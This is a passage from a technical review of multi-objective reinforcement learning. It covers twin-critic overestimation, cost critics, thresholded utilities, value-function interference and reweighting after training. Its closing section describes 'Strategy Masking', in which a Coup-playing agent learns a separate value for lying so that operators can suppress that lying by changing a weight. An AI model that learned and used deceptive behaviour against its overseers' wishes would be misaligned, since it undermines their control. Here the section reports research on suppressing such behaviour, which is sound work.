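MacGlashan and colleagues compared the two rules in SAC-D, a version of SAC that learns a value for each reward component. One update works like this:

1. Draw a stored transition with its vector of rewards, and sample a next action a′ from the current policy.
2. Treat the bonus that SAC gives for acting randomly as one more reward component.
3. Find which of the two target networks gives a′ the lower composite value.
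4. Take every component's next value from that network and train both critics on the resulting targets, r_k + γ Q_k(s′,a′).
5. Adjust the policy to increase the lower of the two critics' composite values, plus the bonus for randomness.
6. Move the target networks slightly towards the critics.

The sign in step 2 of the published pseudocode is worth checking before copying it. The step gives the bonus as γα log π(a′|s′), where α sets its size and π is the probability density of the action, but SAC's own target has a minus sign before this term. Without the minus sign, and with a weight of 1, the agent would be penalised for acting randomly.

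The researchers also tested a naive version, which takes the minimum separately for each component, and SAC-D combined with CAGrad, the gradient method described earlier. The benchmark had eight simulated control tasks with two to nine reward components each: the spacecraft landing, two walks with a two-legged robot and five other movement tasks. They trained each agent ten times on each task and kept the SAC settings published in earlier work.

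Over all eight tasks, the naive version did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D without CAGrad matched or scored slightly below SAC on most tasks. With CAGrad, it did slightly better than SAC overall, but its scores varied more. The naive version and SAC-D differ only in how they take the minimum, so the difference in their performance is direct evidence for the composite rule.

In Ant, however, SAC-D without CAGrad did significantly worse than all the other agents, including the naive one. As described earlier, the cause was large errors in the values of rare episode endings. The component-by-component rule may have helped by accident, because it discards an extreme overestimate of a component whenever the other critic's estimate is lower, whereas the composite rule keeps that overestimate if the same critic's other errors offset it. The researchers did not test this explanation.

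CAGrad largely solved the problem on Ant. At each step, it searches for the update to the shared network that most improves whichever component is improving least. Unlike taking the minimum, it doesn't change the targets.

Decomposition did best on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, where a two-legged robot has to cross obstacles. SAC-D with CAGrad did significantly better than SAC on this task. In case differences in computing speed had affected the data, the researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one training update per step of experience, and SAC-D was still ahead after a million updates. They suggest that predicting several components may have helped the network learn, but make no strong claim about when to expect this.

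CAGrad was also slow. On this task, SAC ran 174 updates per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad 26. A million updates would take about 1.6 hours with SAC and 10.7 hours with SAC-D and CAGrad, although a faster solver might narrow the gap. It seems sensible to start with the composite rule alone and add CAGrad only if one component's training error is much larger than the others'.

### What multi-objective agents do

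Agents that learn many trade-offs at once need a vector of values and often use twin critics too. CAPQL, a 2023 algorithm, is a multi-objective relative of SAC that takes the weights as an input. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) builds on it and describes CAPQL's rule as picking the critic with the lower weighted value, which is the composite rule.

In the printed pseudocode for CAPQL, the policy update contains ωᵀ min Q, where ω is the weight vector. If Q is a vector, this literally means taking the minimum of each component and then weighting the results. The notation is easy to misread, so implementers may want to check the order of these two operations in the code.

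The question does not arise in the main version of Momba, because its critics predict the composite return directly. Štafa and colleagues also trained a version with a separate output for each component, using the composite rule. It performed almost identically to the main version across seven robot-control tasks with two or three objectives.

The study's main measure was hypervolume, which summarises how good and how varied an agent's set of trade-offs is. Momba's hypervolume was about 132% higher than CAPQL's, although both use twin critics. A large part of the improvement came from training the critics to predict a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. A plain network trained this way matched or beat a modern network design that was not. The study did not compare the two minimum rules, so SAC-D remains the main evidence on that choice.

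Basaklar and colleagues extended both Double DQN and TD3. In their TD3 version, the target actor supplies the next action, and an extra training term penalises the angle between the weights and the component values. This version had a larger hypervolume than two earlier methods on four of five robot tasks. However, it combined the angle term with new ways of exploring and reusing experience, so the comparison is weak evidence about overestimation.

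An agent with several policies has a further source of maximisation bias. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) introduced GPI-LS, which scores actions by their weighted values under each of several learned policies and takes the maximum over both policies and actions. This does at least as well as the best of those policies if the values are exact, but noisy values bias the maximum upwards. Four tied actions under ten policies would give 40 estimates. If their errors were independent, the bias would be 2.16 standard deviations, compared with 1.03 for four actions under one policy.

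The critic in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) also outputs a vector and has a design close to SAC's, so adding a twin would require the same choice between the two rules. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* mainly addresses conflicts between components. When two gradients point in opposing directions, it removes the part of the lower-priority gradient that works against the other. Like CAGrad, this changes how the network learns but does not correct biased targets.

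### Averaging and larger ensembles

An agent can also average its estimates instead of taking the lowest. Averaging n independent estimates divides their noise by √n. For the four tied lanes, the maximisation bias falls from 1.03 points with one estimate to 0.73 with two and 0.33 with ten. The bias never becomes negative, and in practice it falls more slowly because networks trained on the same data make similar errors.

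When rewards are decomposed, averaging the critics' values for each component and then adding the averages gives the same total as averaging their composite values. In the example with the two critics, the average is 8.5 for component 1 and 4 for component 2. Their sum, 12.5, is slightly too high, but the component values are closer to the truth than under either minimum rule.

Taking the minimum over more critics makes the estimate more pessimistic. For an action chosen without regard to the estimates, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations too low, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports that none of the numbers of critics tested in SAC improved on the published results for standard robot tasks, with either normal or larger networks.

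Other methods fall between these extremes. Li and colleagues describe Maxmin Q-learning, which takes the lowest of several estimates for each action and then the highest of these across actions. Its bias depends on the number of estimates, so a designer can only adjust it in coarse steps. EBQL picks the next action with one member of an ensemble and estimates its value with all the others. This works like Double Q-learning with a less noisy second estimate, but it still tends to underestimate.

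Truncated quantile critics (TQC), the method from the 2020 paper, allow finer control. Each critic predicts a range of possible returns. The agent pools all its critics' predictions, sorts them and discards the highest few before computing the target. Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the best number to discard differs between tasks, and that finding it by trial and error multiplies the experience needed.

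One solution is to adjust the number of discarded predictions during training. After at least 1,000 steps, the agent compares its value estimates with the returns it received over roughly the last 5,000 steps. If the estimates were too high, it discards more predictions, and if they were too low, it discards fewer. This matched the performance of TQC with the best fixed number for each task. A similar adjustment improved TD3.

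Sorting, like taking the minimum, is harder to apply to several components, because an agent that sorts each component's predictions separately combines the most pessimistic predictions for every component. Comparing estimates with returns is easier to extend, because the agent receives a separate return for each component and can tell which estimates are too high or too low. Dorka and colleagues worked with a single reward and did not try this extension.

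### Why cost critics need the higher estimate

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward while keeping some expected cost, such as energy use or the number of collisions, below a limit. A cost critic estimates that cost. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, rather than the overestimates discussed so far, because they make a forbidden action look acceptable.

Many such agents maximise Q_r − λQ_c, where Q_r is the reward value, Q_c is the cost value and λ is a multiplier. λ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Because of the minus sign, the agent favours actions whose cost estimates are too low. If four routes have the same true cost and the robot picks the one with the lowest estimated cost, it underestimates the cost by 1.03 standard deviations on average. Using the higher of two cost critics' estimates turns this into a slight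 overestimate of 0.13 standard deviations.

Taking the minimum of two critics, as TD3 does, is the wrong correction for a cost critic because it selects the lower cost estimate. Suppose the limit is 3 units of charge and the ramp really uses 4, but the robot's two cost critics estimate 2.8 and 4.6. The ramp is within the limit under the lower estimate and over it under the higher one. If the cost is stored as a negative reward, as the energy component is, the minimum is already the cautious estimate.

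The composite rule from SAC-D corrects in the right direction for ranking actions, because it compares totals. With λ = 1, suppose the first pair of critics estimates a reward of 8 and a cost of 2.8, and the second pair a reward of 11 and a cost of 4.6. The totals are 5.2 and 6.4, so the rule picks the first pair, which has the lower total. But that pair also has the lower cost estimate, and 2.8 would satisfy the limit. An agent with a hard limit needs a separate, higher cost estimate to check it, whatever rule it uses to rank actions.

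Errors in the cost critic can also affect the multiplier λ. If the agent updates λ from cost estimates that are too low, λ falls, and the agent gives less and less weight to a limit it is already breaking. If the estimates are too high, λ can keep rising after the agent complies with the limit, until the robot delivers almost nothing. Updating λ from the costs measured in recent episodes avoids both problems, although these measurements are noisy and arrive late.

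All of this is reasoning from the arithmetic. TD3, SAC-D and Momba learned from rewards without cost limits, so their results can't show how much a higher cost estimate reduces violations or lowers reward.

### When low estimates do more harm

Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those estimates rarely spread to other states. This is a good argument for actions the agent rejects, but taking the minimum of the critics' estimates also lowers the value of the action it takes, and bootstrapping spreads that error to other states. If every step underestimates the value by 0.56 points and γ is 0.99, the error far from the goal approaches 55 points. This worst case assumes that the noise never decreases and the actor never exploits it, but it shows that small underestimates can add up just as overestimates do.

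Low estimates can also stop the agent from exploring. Suppose a familiar action is worth 7, and twin critics estimate an unfamiliar one at 12 and 4 when its true value is 9. An agent that uses the lower estimate will choose the unfamiliar action only by chance, so it may never collect the data that would correct the 4. An agent that averages the two gets 8 and tries it. The problem is worst for components with rare bonuses, since the critics' estimates are likely to differ most for rewards that seldom appear in the data. For a rare crash penalty, though, the designer may want this caution. Fujimoto and colleagues list the preference for well-understood states as a benefit, because it makes policy updates safer.

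The evidence doesn't consistently favour overestimation or underestimation. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which underestimation slowed learning and hurt performance more than overestimation did. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude from their own results and others' that overestimation can help or harm depending on the situation. A fixed amount of pessimism is therefore unlikely to suit every task.

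A simple formula makes the amount adjustable. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them, so the agent can use

average − β × distance

with the two critics' composite values. Setting β to 0.5 gives the minimum and 0 gives the average. For a cost critic, −0.5 gives the higher estimate.

For a linear objective, I would start with the composite minimum and then check the estimates against returns. Nagarajan and colleagues measure overestimation by running the agent with almost no exploration and subtracting the average discounted return from the average estimate over the same states and actions. The same method works for each component separately. If the composite value is clearly too low and the agent rarely tries anything new, β is probably too high. If the composite value is accurate but two components have large errors in opposite directions, changing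 β will not help much, and those components need better data or inputs.

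## Thresholds and other non-linear ways of combining components

Some objectives need a non-linear utility function. Examples are the delivery robot's limit of 3 units of charge and an operator's wish to prioritize whichever component is doing worst. Under such a function, even an error shared by all actions can make a poor action look best.

### Why a shared error can reverse the ranking

Suppose every action's value for component k is too high by the same amount, δ_k. A weighted sum rises by Σ w_kδ_k for every action, so the order doesn't change. For a smooth non-linear utility function and a small error,

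U(Q + δ) ≈ U(Q) + Σ δ_k ∂U/∂Q_k

The slopes ∂U/∂Q_k depend on the action's own component values, so the same error can raise one action's utility more than another's.

Take two components on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the utility be their geometric mean, √(Q₁Q₂), which is low whenever either component is low:

| Action | True values | True utility | Values with an error of +0.1 | Estimated utility |
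| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.90, 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.00, 0.18 | 0.42 |

Action b gains more because its second component is close to zero, where the geometric mean rises steeply. The agent therefore chooses b, even though every estimate is off by the same amount.

### Thresholded ordering and Chebyshev distance

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) ranks actions by one component until it reaches a required level, and then by another. If component 1 has to reach a threshold τ, the agent prefers action a to action b when

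min(Q₁(a), τ) > min(Q₁(b), τ)

If the two sides are equal, it prefers the action with the higher Q₂. Any improvement in component 1 beyond τ counts for nothing.

Chebyshev distance measures how far an action falls short of an ideal point z*, which has the best attainable value of every component. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts:

U = −max_k w_k|z*_k − Q_k|

When an action's utility is the negative of its largest weighted shortfall, a shared error can reverse the ranking because different actions may have their largest weighted shortfall in different components. Suppose the weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Action a falls short by 3 in component 1 and 10 in component 2, so its utility is −0.35 × 10 = −3.5. Action b falls short by 6 and 5, so its utility is −0.65 × 6 = −3.9. An error of +2.5 in every value reduces a's largest weighted shortfall by 0.35 × 2.5, to 2.63, and b's by 0.65 ×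 2.5, to 2.28, so b then looks better.

This assumes that z* stays fixed. Designers usually set it from the highest returns the agent has received, which don't contain the overestimation error. If they set it from the inflated value estimates, a shared error would cancel.

### Ten treasure-hunting policies

Vamplew and colleagues compared these two utility functions with a weighted sum in the treasure-hunting experiment mentioned earlier. The task is a version of Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine crosses a small grid to reach treasures, and richer ones take longer to reach. None of the ten policies is worse than another on both treasure and time, but a weighted sum can make only four of them optimal, whatever the weights. This is one reason to use a non-linear utility function.

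The researchers treated the ten policies as the arms of a bandit, a task with a single choice and no later states. They drew 1,000 random settings for each utility function, from ranges that made each policy optimal about equally often:

| Utility function | Formula | Random setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | w₁ × treasure + w₂ × time | w₁ from 0.17 to 0.65, w₂ = 1 − w₁ |
| TLO | Treasure if time ≥ τ, otherwise time | τ from −20 to 0 |
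| Chebyshev | −max(w₁\|20.1 − treasure\|, w₂\|−0.9 − time\|) | w₁ from 0.01 to 0.99, w₂ = 1 − w₁ |

Time is a negative number here, so a threshold of −13 allows at most 13 steps. The TLO formula ranks every policy within the limit above every policy outside it because treasure is always positive and time is always negative.

For each draw, the agent took the arm with the highest estimated utility. In the consistent condition, every value of every arm had the same error, δ. In the inconsistent condition, each value had its own random error between 0 and δ. The experiment covered values of δ from 0 to 5.

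Besides counting wrong choices, they measured regret, the utility lost by not taking the best arm. Because the three utility functions have different scales, they divided the regret by that of the worst arm, so 0 means no loss and 1 means the worst possible choice.

Consistent errors never misled the linear agent. The TLO agent made many mistakes even with the smallest consistent errors, and almost all its choices were wrong with the largest. The Chebyshev agent made some mistakes, but they were fewer and less serious than the TLO agent's.

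Inconsistent errors did more harm than consistent ones under all three utility functions. The random errors average half of δ, so an inconsistent δ of 0.4 should be compared with a consistent δ of 0.2. TLO was still much worse than the weighted sum on both measures. Chebyshev led to more wrong choices than the weighted sum, but its normalised regret was slightly lower when the inconsistent errors were large.

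### Fourteen steps under a limit of thirteen

One policy from the experiment shows why TLO is so sensitive. Its true return is 18.5 for treasure and −14 for time. The threshold is −13, so the policy misses it by one step. Its utility is therefore −14, and it ranks eighth out of ten.

An error of +2.5 in every value changes the policy's estimates to 21 and −11.5. The policy now appears to meet the limit, so its estimated utility rises by 35 to 21, and it ranks first.

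A shared error in the thresholded component has the same effect as a looser threshold. Here the agent behaves as if the limit were 15.5 steps. It makes a mistake whenever a policy with more treasure exceeds the true limit by no more than the error. As the error grows, such a policy exists for almost any limit, which explains why nearly all of TLO's choices were eventually wrong.

Overestimating a negative time value means underestimating the time used, so the agent may exceed the limit. Underestimates carry this risk for any limit, as with the cost critics in the previous section. If all the time values were instead 2.5 too low, the agent would obey the limit but might give up treasure unnecessarily.

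The experiment shows how sensitive each utility function is to a given error, but not how large a trained agent's errors would be. The agent did not learn any values, and Vamplew and colleagues did not test a deep network. The task had only one decision, so errors could not spread through bootstrapping. Equal errors in treasure and time are also artificial, since the two components have different units. How often a deep agent with a threshold makes such mistakes is still an open question.

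### Average returns or average utility

When outcomes are random, a non-linear utility function can mean two different things. The agent can average the returns first and then apply the utility function, or apply it to each episode's return and then average the results:

Utility of expected returns = U(E[Σ γ^t r_t])

Expected utility of returns = E[U(Σ γ^t r_t)]

Here r_t is the vector of rewards at step t. Researchers call the first criterion the scalarised expected return (SER) and the second the expected scalarised return (ESR). The two are equal for a weighted sum.

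Suppose a delivery route uses 1 unit of charge on half of all trips and 5 units on the rest, and the limit is 3. The route is acceptable under the first criterion because its average use is exactly 3, but under the second it breaks the limit on half of all trips. The first criterion is appropriate when the limit is a monthly energy budget, and the second when the battery holds only 3 units.

*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with commuting and medicine. A commuter may accept an occasional long journey if the average is short. A patient cares about the outcome of their own treatment, so a good average across patients is not enough.

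An auditor has to know which criterion the designer intended before calling a value wrong. An agent that learns only expected component values has enough information to apply the first criterion but generally not the second.

### Value function interference

Vamplew and colleagues also identified a problem that occurs without any overestimation, which they call value function interference. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a return of (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), and the utility function values both at 9. The expected utility is therefore 9. But Q-learning with a vector of values learns the average return, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. (These numbers fit the utility function U = 2v₁ − v₂v₃.)

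If the outcome is really random, 5 is correct under the first criterion and 9 under the second. But in a task with no randomness, interference can make the agent wrong under both criteria.

In their test, the agent starts in state A. One action there leads to state B, where the agent can choose between the same two returns. The other action in A leads to a return with a utility of 7. The agent should go to B, where either choice is worth 9. But because the two choices are tied, an agent that breaks ties at random sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. Its estimate for going to B then lies somewhere between the two vectors:

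(7, −5 + 4x, −1 − 4x), with x between 0 and 1

The utility of this estimate is 9 + 16x² − 16x, which is below 7 when x is between about 0.15 and 0.85. The agent therefore avoids B for roughly 70% of the possible mixtures.

The experiments covered many combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 100 trials of 500 episodes for each. With random tie-breaking, agents learned the wrong policy in the vast majority of trials across large parts of this range. Intermediate learning rates were the worst, because a single update moves the estimate about halfway from one vector to the other.

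Always choosing the lower-numbered action in a tie reduced the number of wrong results by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. Always choosing the higher-numbered action reduced it by 1,385, so most of the improvement came from consistency rather than from favoring the right action. In some settings the agent still failed in every trial, probably because the greedy action in B also changes while the agent is learning. When the researchers removed the tie by making one option's first reward 0.0001 lower, the agent found the best policy in almost all trials.

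Interference needs a different remedy from overestimation. Each component value in (7, −3, −3) is the correct average of what the agent experienced, so twin critics or a double estimator would not help, since they would only estimate the same average more accurately. But inflated or noisy estimates can create the condition for interference if they keep changing the greedy action, because earlier states then learn a mixture of different returns. Vamplew and colleagues expect deep networks to be especially vulnerable because their greedy actions change often, but they tested only agents that store values in tables.

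### Noisy estimates close to a threshold

Under a weighted sum, a small estimation error can reverse the agent's preference only between actions of similar value, so the loss is small. With a threshold, a small error can cause a large loss. Ding and colleagues give an example in which action 1 has component values of 10 and 5, and action 2 has 8.5 and 6. The utility is the second value, minus 100 if the first is not above 8.8. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example works only with 8.8.) Overestimating action 2's first value by 0.5 raises its estimated utility from −94 to 6, so the agent chooses it over action 1, which has a utility of 5, and loses 99 points.

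They used a small task called Space Traders to measure the effect of noise on learning. A ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, taking one of three routes on each leg. The indirect route is slow but always succeeds, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. The goal is to minimise average time while completing at least 88% of missions, so the first of the two criteria applies. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average.

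Ding and colleagues ran each of four methods 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run. They used either a constant learning rate of 0.01 or one that fell gradually to zero, so that random outcomes late in training had less effect. The paper's 2024 preprint gives the number of runs that ended with the best policy:

| Method | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Q-learning with a vector of values | 1 | 0 |
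| The same, with a penalty for failure | 10 | 20 |
| Adding statistics from other episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

Standard Q-learning fails for a reason unrelated to noise. Once the ship has reached planet B, the direct route home has a 90% chance of success, which is above the required 88%. The agent ignores the missions that failed on the way out, so it always returns directly. It therefore has to fly out by the slow route to keep the overall success rate above 88%. This takes 19.9 units of time. With less noise, the agent made this mistake in all 20 runs.

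In the last method, the agent estimates the returns of all nine possible policies and picks one before setting off. It therefore cannot make the mistake above, which makes this method the cleanest test of noise. With a constant learning rate, the agent still chose the wrong policy in 6 of 20 runs.

A rough calculation gives a similar result. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimated success rate of the best policy has a standard deviation of about 0.021. The true rate is 0.02 above the threshold, so the estimate falls below the threshold about 17% of the time. Two faster policies have true success rates of 85%, and each one's estimate passes the threshold about 12% of the time. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the agent ranks the best policy first about 64% of the time, or in 13 of 20 runs.

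The other methods work only in some tasks. The failure penalty stopped working when Ding and colleagues added an intermediate state to the outward journey, and the extra statistics led to the wrong policy when they swapped the time penalties of the two legs. Choosing a whole policy worked in nearly every run on all versions of the task, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, reaching 59,049 with three actions and ten states.

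Lowering the learning rate over time is therefore an easy first step for an agent with a threshold. It reduces the noise from random outcomes but does not correct a bias that the agent keeps learning, such as maximisation bias in a neural network.

### Thresholds in deep networks

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020) write in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* that overestimation is "of great relevance" to agents with thresholds, because it may stop the agents from keeping their guarantees. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart with little force while limiting how often the pole and the cart left a desired range. With both limits at 5%, the pole was out of range 0.6% of the time and the cart 0.3%. With both limits at 15%, the figures were 8.5% and 12.2%.

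Giuseppi and Pietrabissa used Double DQN to reduce overestimation but did not compare it with ordinary DQN. They trained a separate network for each cost with the own-best rule described earlier. Because the agent switches between goals, even a perfectly trained network may underestimate its cost, and Double DQN cannot remove this error.

Some versions of TLO also apply the threshold inside the learning target, storing min(Q, τ) instead of Q. In *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Czarnecki (2018) calculated how much error this tolerates. In a safe state, the stored value should be exactly τ. If the estimate for the next state is too low by more than (1 − 1/γ)τ, the target drops below τ, and the safe state begins to look unsafe. With a threshold of −0.2 and γ = 0.99, the largest tolerable error is about 0.002.

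Li and Czarnecki therefore learned the full values and used a relative threshold. The agent keeps every action that satisfies

Q_k(s,a) ≥ max Q_k(s,a′) + τ_k

where τ_k is now a negative tolerance, and the maximum is over the actions still allowed by the more important objectives. An error shared by all actions appears on both sides and cancels. The disadvantage is that the rule no longer enforces an absolute limit. If every available action is dangerous, the agent still accepts the least dangerous ones. The tolerance can also accumulate over time, up to τ_k/(1 − γ), which is −20 with the numbers above.

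In 1,000 simulated drives through an intersection, the agent with relative thresholds collided in 10.9%, compared with 32.9% for a DQN trained on a weighted sum of the rewards. A version that also learned a separate value for each nearby vehicle collided in 3.6%. These results support ordering the objectives by importance, but they don't show how much the relative threshold helped, because Li and Czarnecki didn't test a fixed threshold.

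### What the remedies can fix

The proposed remedies address different problems, and there is direct evidence about overestimation for only two of them:

| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | Tested against overestimation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn the distribution of returns | Interference, if the goal is expected utility | More to learn | No |
| Learn one value from shaped utility | Interference, if the goal is expected utility | No component values | No |
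| Add a margin to the threshold | Errors no larger than the margin | Rejects some good actions | No |
| Use a smoother utility function | Large losses from small errors | Changes the objective | Only with simulated errors |
| Train towards observed returns | Inflated component values | An extra setting to tune | Yes, on one simulated robot |

**Return distributions.** An agent that learns the probability of each return can apply the utility function to every return and then average the results. In the interference example, it would learn that (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1) each have a probability of one half, and correctly calculate an expected utility of 9. *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Hayes, Reymond and Roijers, 2021) uses this idea in a planning algorithm that learns a distribution over the utility of an episode.

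Comparing return distributions can also identify good policies that comparing averages would miss. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) describes a case in which one policy was best for two users with different utility functions, although another policy had better average returns. The first policy gave the users expected utilities of 49.59 and 6.49, compared with 34.87 and 5.37 if they had chosen only among policies with the best average returns. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that a planning method based on distributions can optimise any expected utility in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

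None of this prevents overestimation. Suppose a policy's time return varies evenly between −18 and −10, and the threshold is −13. The true chance of meeting it is 37.5%, but if the whole distribution is estimated 2.5 points too high, the estimated chance is 69%. This chance rises gradually as the error grows, whereas a threshold on the average return switches from unmet to met at a single point. But if the policy always takes exactly 14 steps, the same 2.5-point error raises the estimated chance from 0 to 100%. Zhang and colleagues trained a deep network to predict the joint distribution of several returns, but their work does not test how overestimation affects thresholds, because the network chose actions by their expected total.

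**Shaped utility.** The agent can also use the change in utility at each step as an ordinary reward, calculating utility from the rewards collected so far. Without discounting, these changes add up to the episode's final utility minus its starting utility, so a standard algorithm can maximise expected utility. The agent has to observe the total collected so far, because using the same amount of charge may be harmless early in a trip but break the limit later.

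*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to train policies for many utility functions. The approach rules out interference because the agent learns no vectors to average. An error shared by all actions is harmless again, since the agent ranks them by a single value. But ordinary maximisation bias remains, and the rewards still jump at the threshold. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that shaped utility may reduce the sensitivity to overestimation, but they did not test this. The agent also no longer has separate component values, so an auditor cannot see which objective caused a choice.

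A designer who knows that the time values are at most 2.5 points too high can add a margin by raising the threshold from −13 to −10.5. Every action that passes then truly meets the original limit. The margin restores the correct set of actions if all the values are exactly 2.5 too high, but if the errors vary, it also rejects some acceptable actions whose values are accurate. The margin has to cover the error in the actions the agent chooses. These tend to be the most overestimated, so the average error over all actions is too small a margin.

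**Smoother utilities.** Instead of setting a hard limit, the designer could subtract 4 points of treasure for each step over 13. The 14-step policy would then have a true utility of 14.5 and an estimated utility of 21, so the error of 2.5 would raise the estimate by 6.5 points instead of 35. If an error of 1 point in every component can change the utility by at most L, an error of ε can change it by at most Lε, and the chosen action's utility is at most 2Lε below the best action's. A hard threshold has no such bound. But a penalty also allows the agent to exceed 13 steps for enough treasure, which is unacceptable if the limit is absolute. The only evidence for smoother utilities is the bandit experiment, where Chebyshev did better than TLO, but those two functions express different goals.

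**Observed returns.** El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, trained deep networks with a family of utility functions called power means:

U = ((1/n) Σ Q_k^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of components, whose values the researchers scale to between 0 and 1. The utility function is an ordinary average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest component value as p becomes very negative. El Mabsout and colleagues accept earlier evidence that overestimation may not slow learning with a single reward. They consider it critical with several components because the priority the utility function gives each objective depends on how the component values compare.

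Their agent stores each component's discounted return after each action. During training, an extra term pulls the component values towards these returns. These returns usually come from an older policy with added exploration, so they tend to be lower than the current policy's true values and counteract overestimation.

On a simulated hopping robot, with target-network settings chosen to make learning less stable, the average error after 38,000 steps was 0.627 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra term reduced it to 0.146, or to 0.138 with a higher weight. This is direct evidence that the term works in a deep network with a non-linear utility function. However, the comparison measured errors in the values, not how often the agent's choices improved. The full method learned quickly on several tasks, but El Mabsout and colleagues list lower final performance as a limitation.

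### Bias in policy-gradient methods

Ding and colleagues recommend trying policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly to improve its overall result. These methods don't have to evaluate each state in isolation, so they avoid the mistake that standard Q-learning made in Space Traders. But Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a non-linear utility function introduces a bias into these methods too.

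Let J_k be the policy's expected return for component k. The direction that improves the utility f is

Σ_k (∂f/∂J_k) ∇J_k

The slope ∂f/∂J_k determines how much weight component k gets in the update. The agent has to estimate J_k from a batch of episodes. Even if that estimate is right on average, the slope calculated from it may not be. Suppose the utility is the logarithm of the return, so its slope is 1/J, and the true return is 2. If the estimate is 1 half the time and 3 otherwise, the average slope is 0.67 instead of 0.5, and the component gets a third too much weight.

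The bias shrinks as the batch grows, but Ganesh and Aggarwal show that it shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of episodes if the only assumption is that the slopes change at a limited rate. Existing methods then need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a policy within ε of the best. Halving ε therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary single reward.

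Their solution imitates a large batch at a low average cost:

1. Draw a random level q, where each level is half as likely as the one before, and run 2^q episodes.
2. Estimate the slope from the first episode alone, from the first half of the episodes, and from all of them.
3. Subtract the half-batch estimate from the full-batch estimate, multiply the difference by 2^q, and add it to the single-episode estimate.

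If 2^q exceeds a set maximum, the agent uses only the single-episode estimate. Multiplying by 2^q compensates for how rarely each level occurs, so on average the differences add up to the estimate from the largest batch. With a maximum of 1,024 episodes, the method runs about ten episodes on average. This restores the usual 1/ε² rate.

The correction is unnecessary if the utility function is smooth enough that its second derivatives also change at a limited rate. The bias then shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, and a standard natural policy-gradient method reaches the same 1/ε² rate. Common fairness objectives meet this condition as long as every component's return stays above some positive minimum. Neither guarantee covers TLO, because a hard threshold makes the utility jump.

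## Changing the weights after training and learning for many weightings

An agent that learns a separate value for each reward component combines these values only when it chooses an action, so its operator can change the weights without retraining it. But new weights usually lead to different actions, and the stored values still estimate the returns from the old ones.

### Old values under new weights

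Suppose the delivery robot is in the warehouse, one step from the depot. It learned its values with both weights at 1, so they are based on taking the road from the depot. If the operator cuts the energy weight to 0.2, the robot will take the ramp instead.

| Driving to the depot | Delivery value | Energy value | Composite value at the new weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored values, which assume the road | 8.1 | −2.71 | 7.56 |
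| True values, now that the robot takes the ramp | 9 | −4.6 | 8.08 |

The stored energy value is 1.89 points too high, although the robot learned it perfectly. If a courier in the warehouse offered 7.8 points for the parcel, the robot would hand it over and lose 0.28 points.

If the stored values are exact for the old policy, an agent that acts greedily on them under the new weights does at least as well as the old policy would, so the stored composite value is never too high. The component values can be wrong in either direction, and here one is too low and the other too high.

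Real estimates also contain errors, and a larger weight magnifies them. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point in the main component and 0.5 in a second component, which had a weight of 0 during training. Two actions differ by 1 point in the main component and have the same true value in the second. With the second component's weight at 0, the agent picks the worse action 24% of the time. At −5, it does so 40% of the time, and the second component contributes 86% of the error variance. Its errors could not affect any choice during training, so they would not have shown up in the agent's performance.

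### Suppressing lies in a card game

In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) change weights as a safety measure. Their agent learns a separate value for lying, an unwanted behaviour, and the operator suppresses lying by changing the weight on that value after training.

They tested this in Coup, a card game in which each player starts with two hidden cards. Each card shows a role that permits certain actions, such as taking three coins, but players may claim roles they don't hold. When an opponent challenges a claim, the player who made it loses a card if it was false, and the challenger loses one if it was true. The last player with any cards wins.

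The reward has four components: 10 points for winning, and 1 point each for a successful challenge, a successful lie and baiting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. The agent learns with a version of DQN in which every component uses the composite-best next action. A component with a weight of 0 has no effect on the agent's choices, but the agent still learns its value. The opponents come from a league of earlier versions of the agent and players trained to exploit them.

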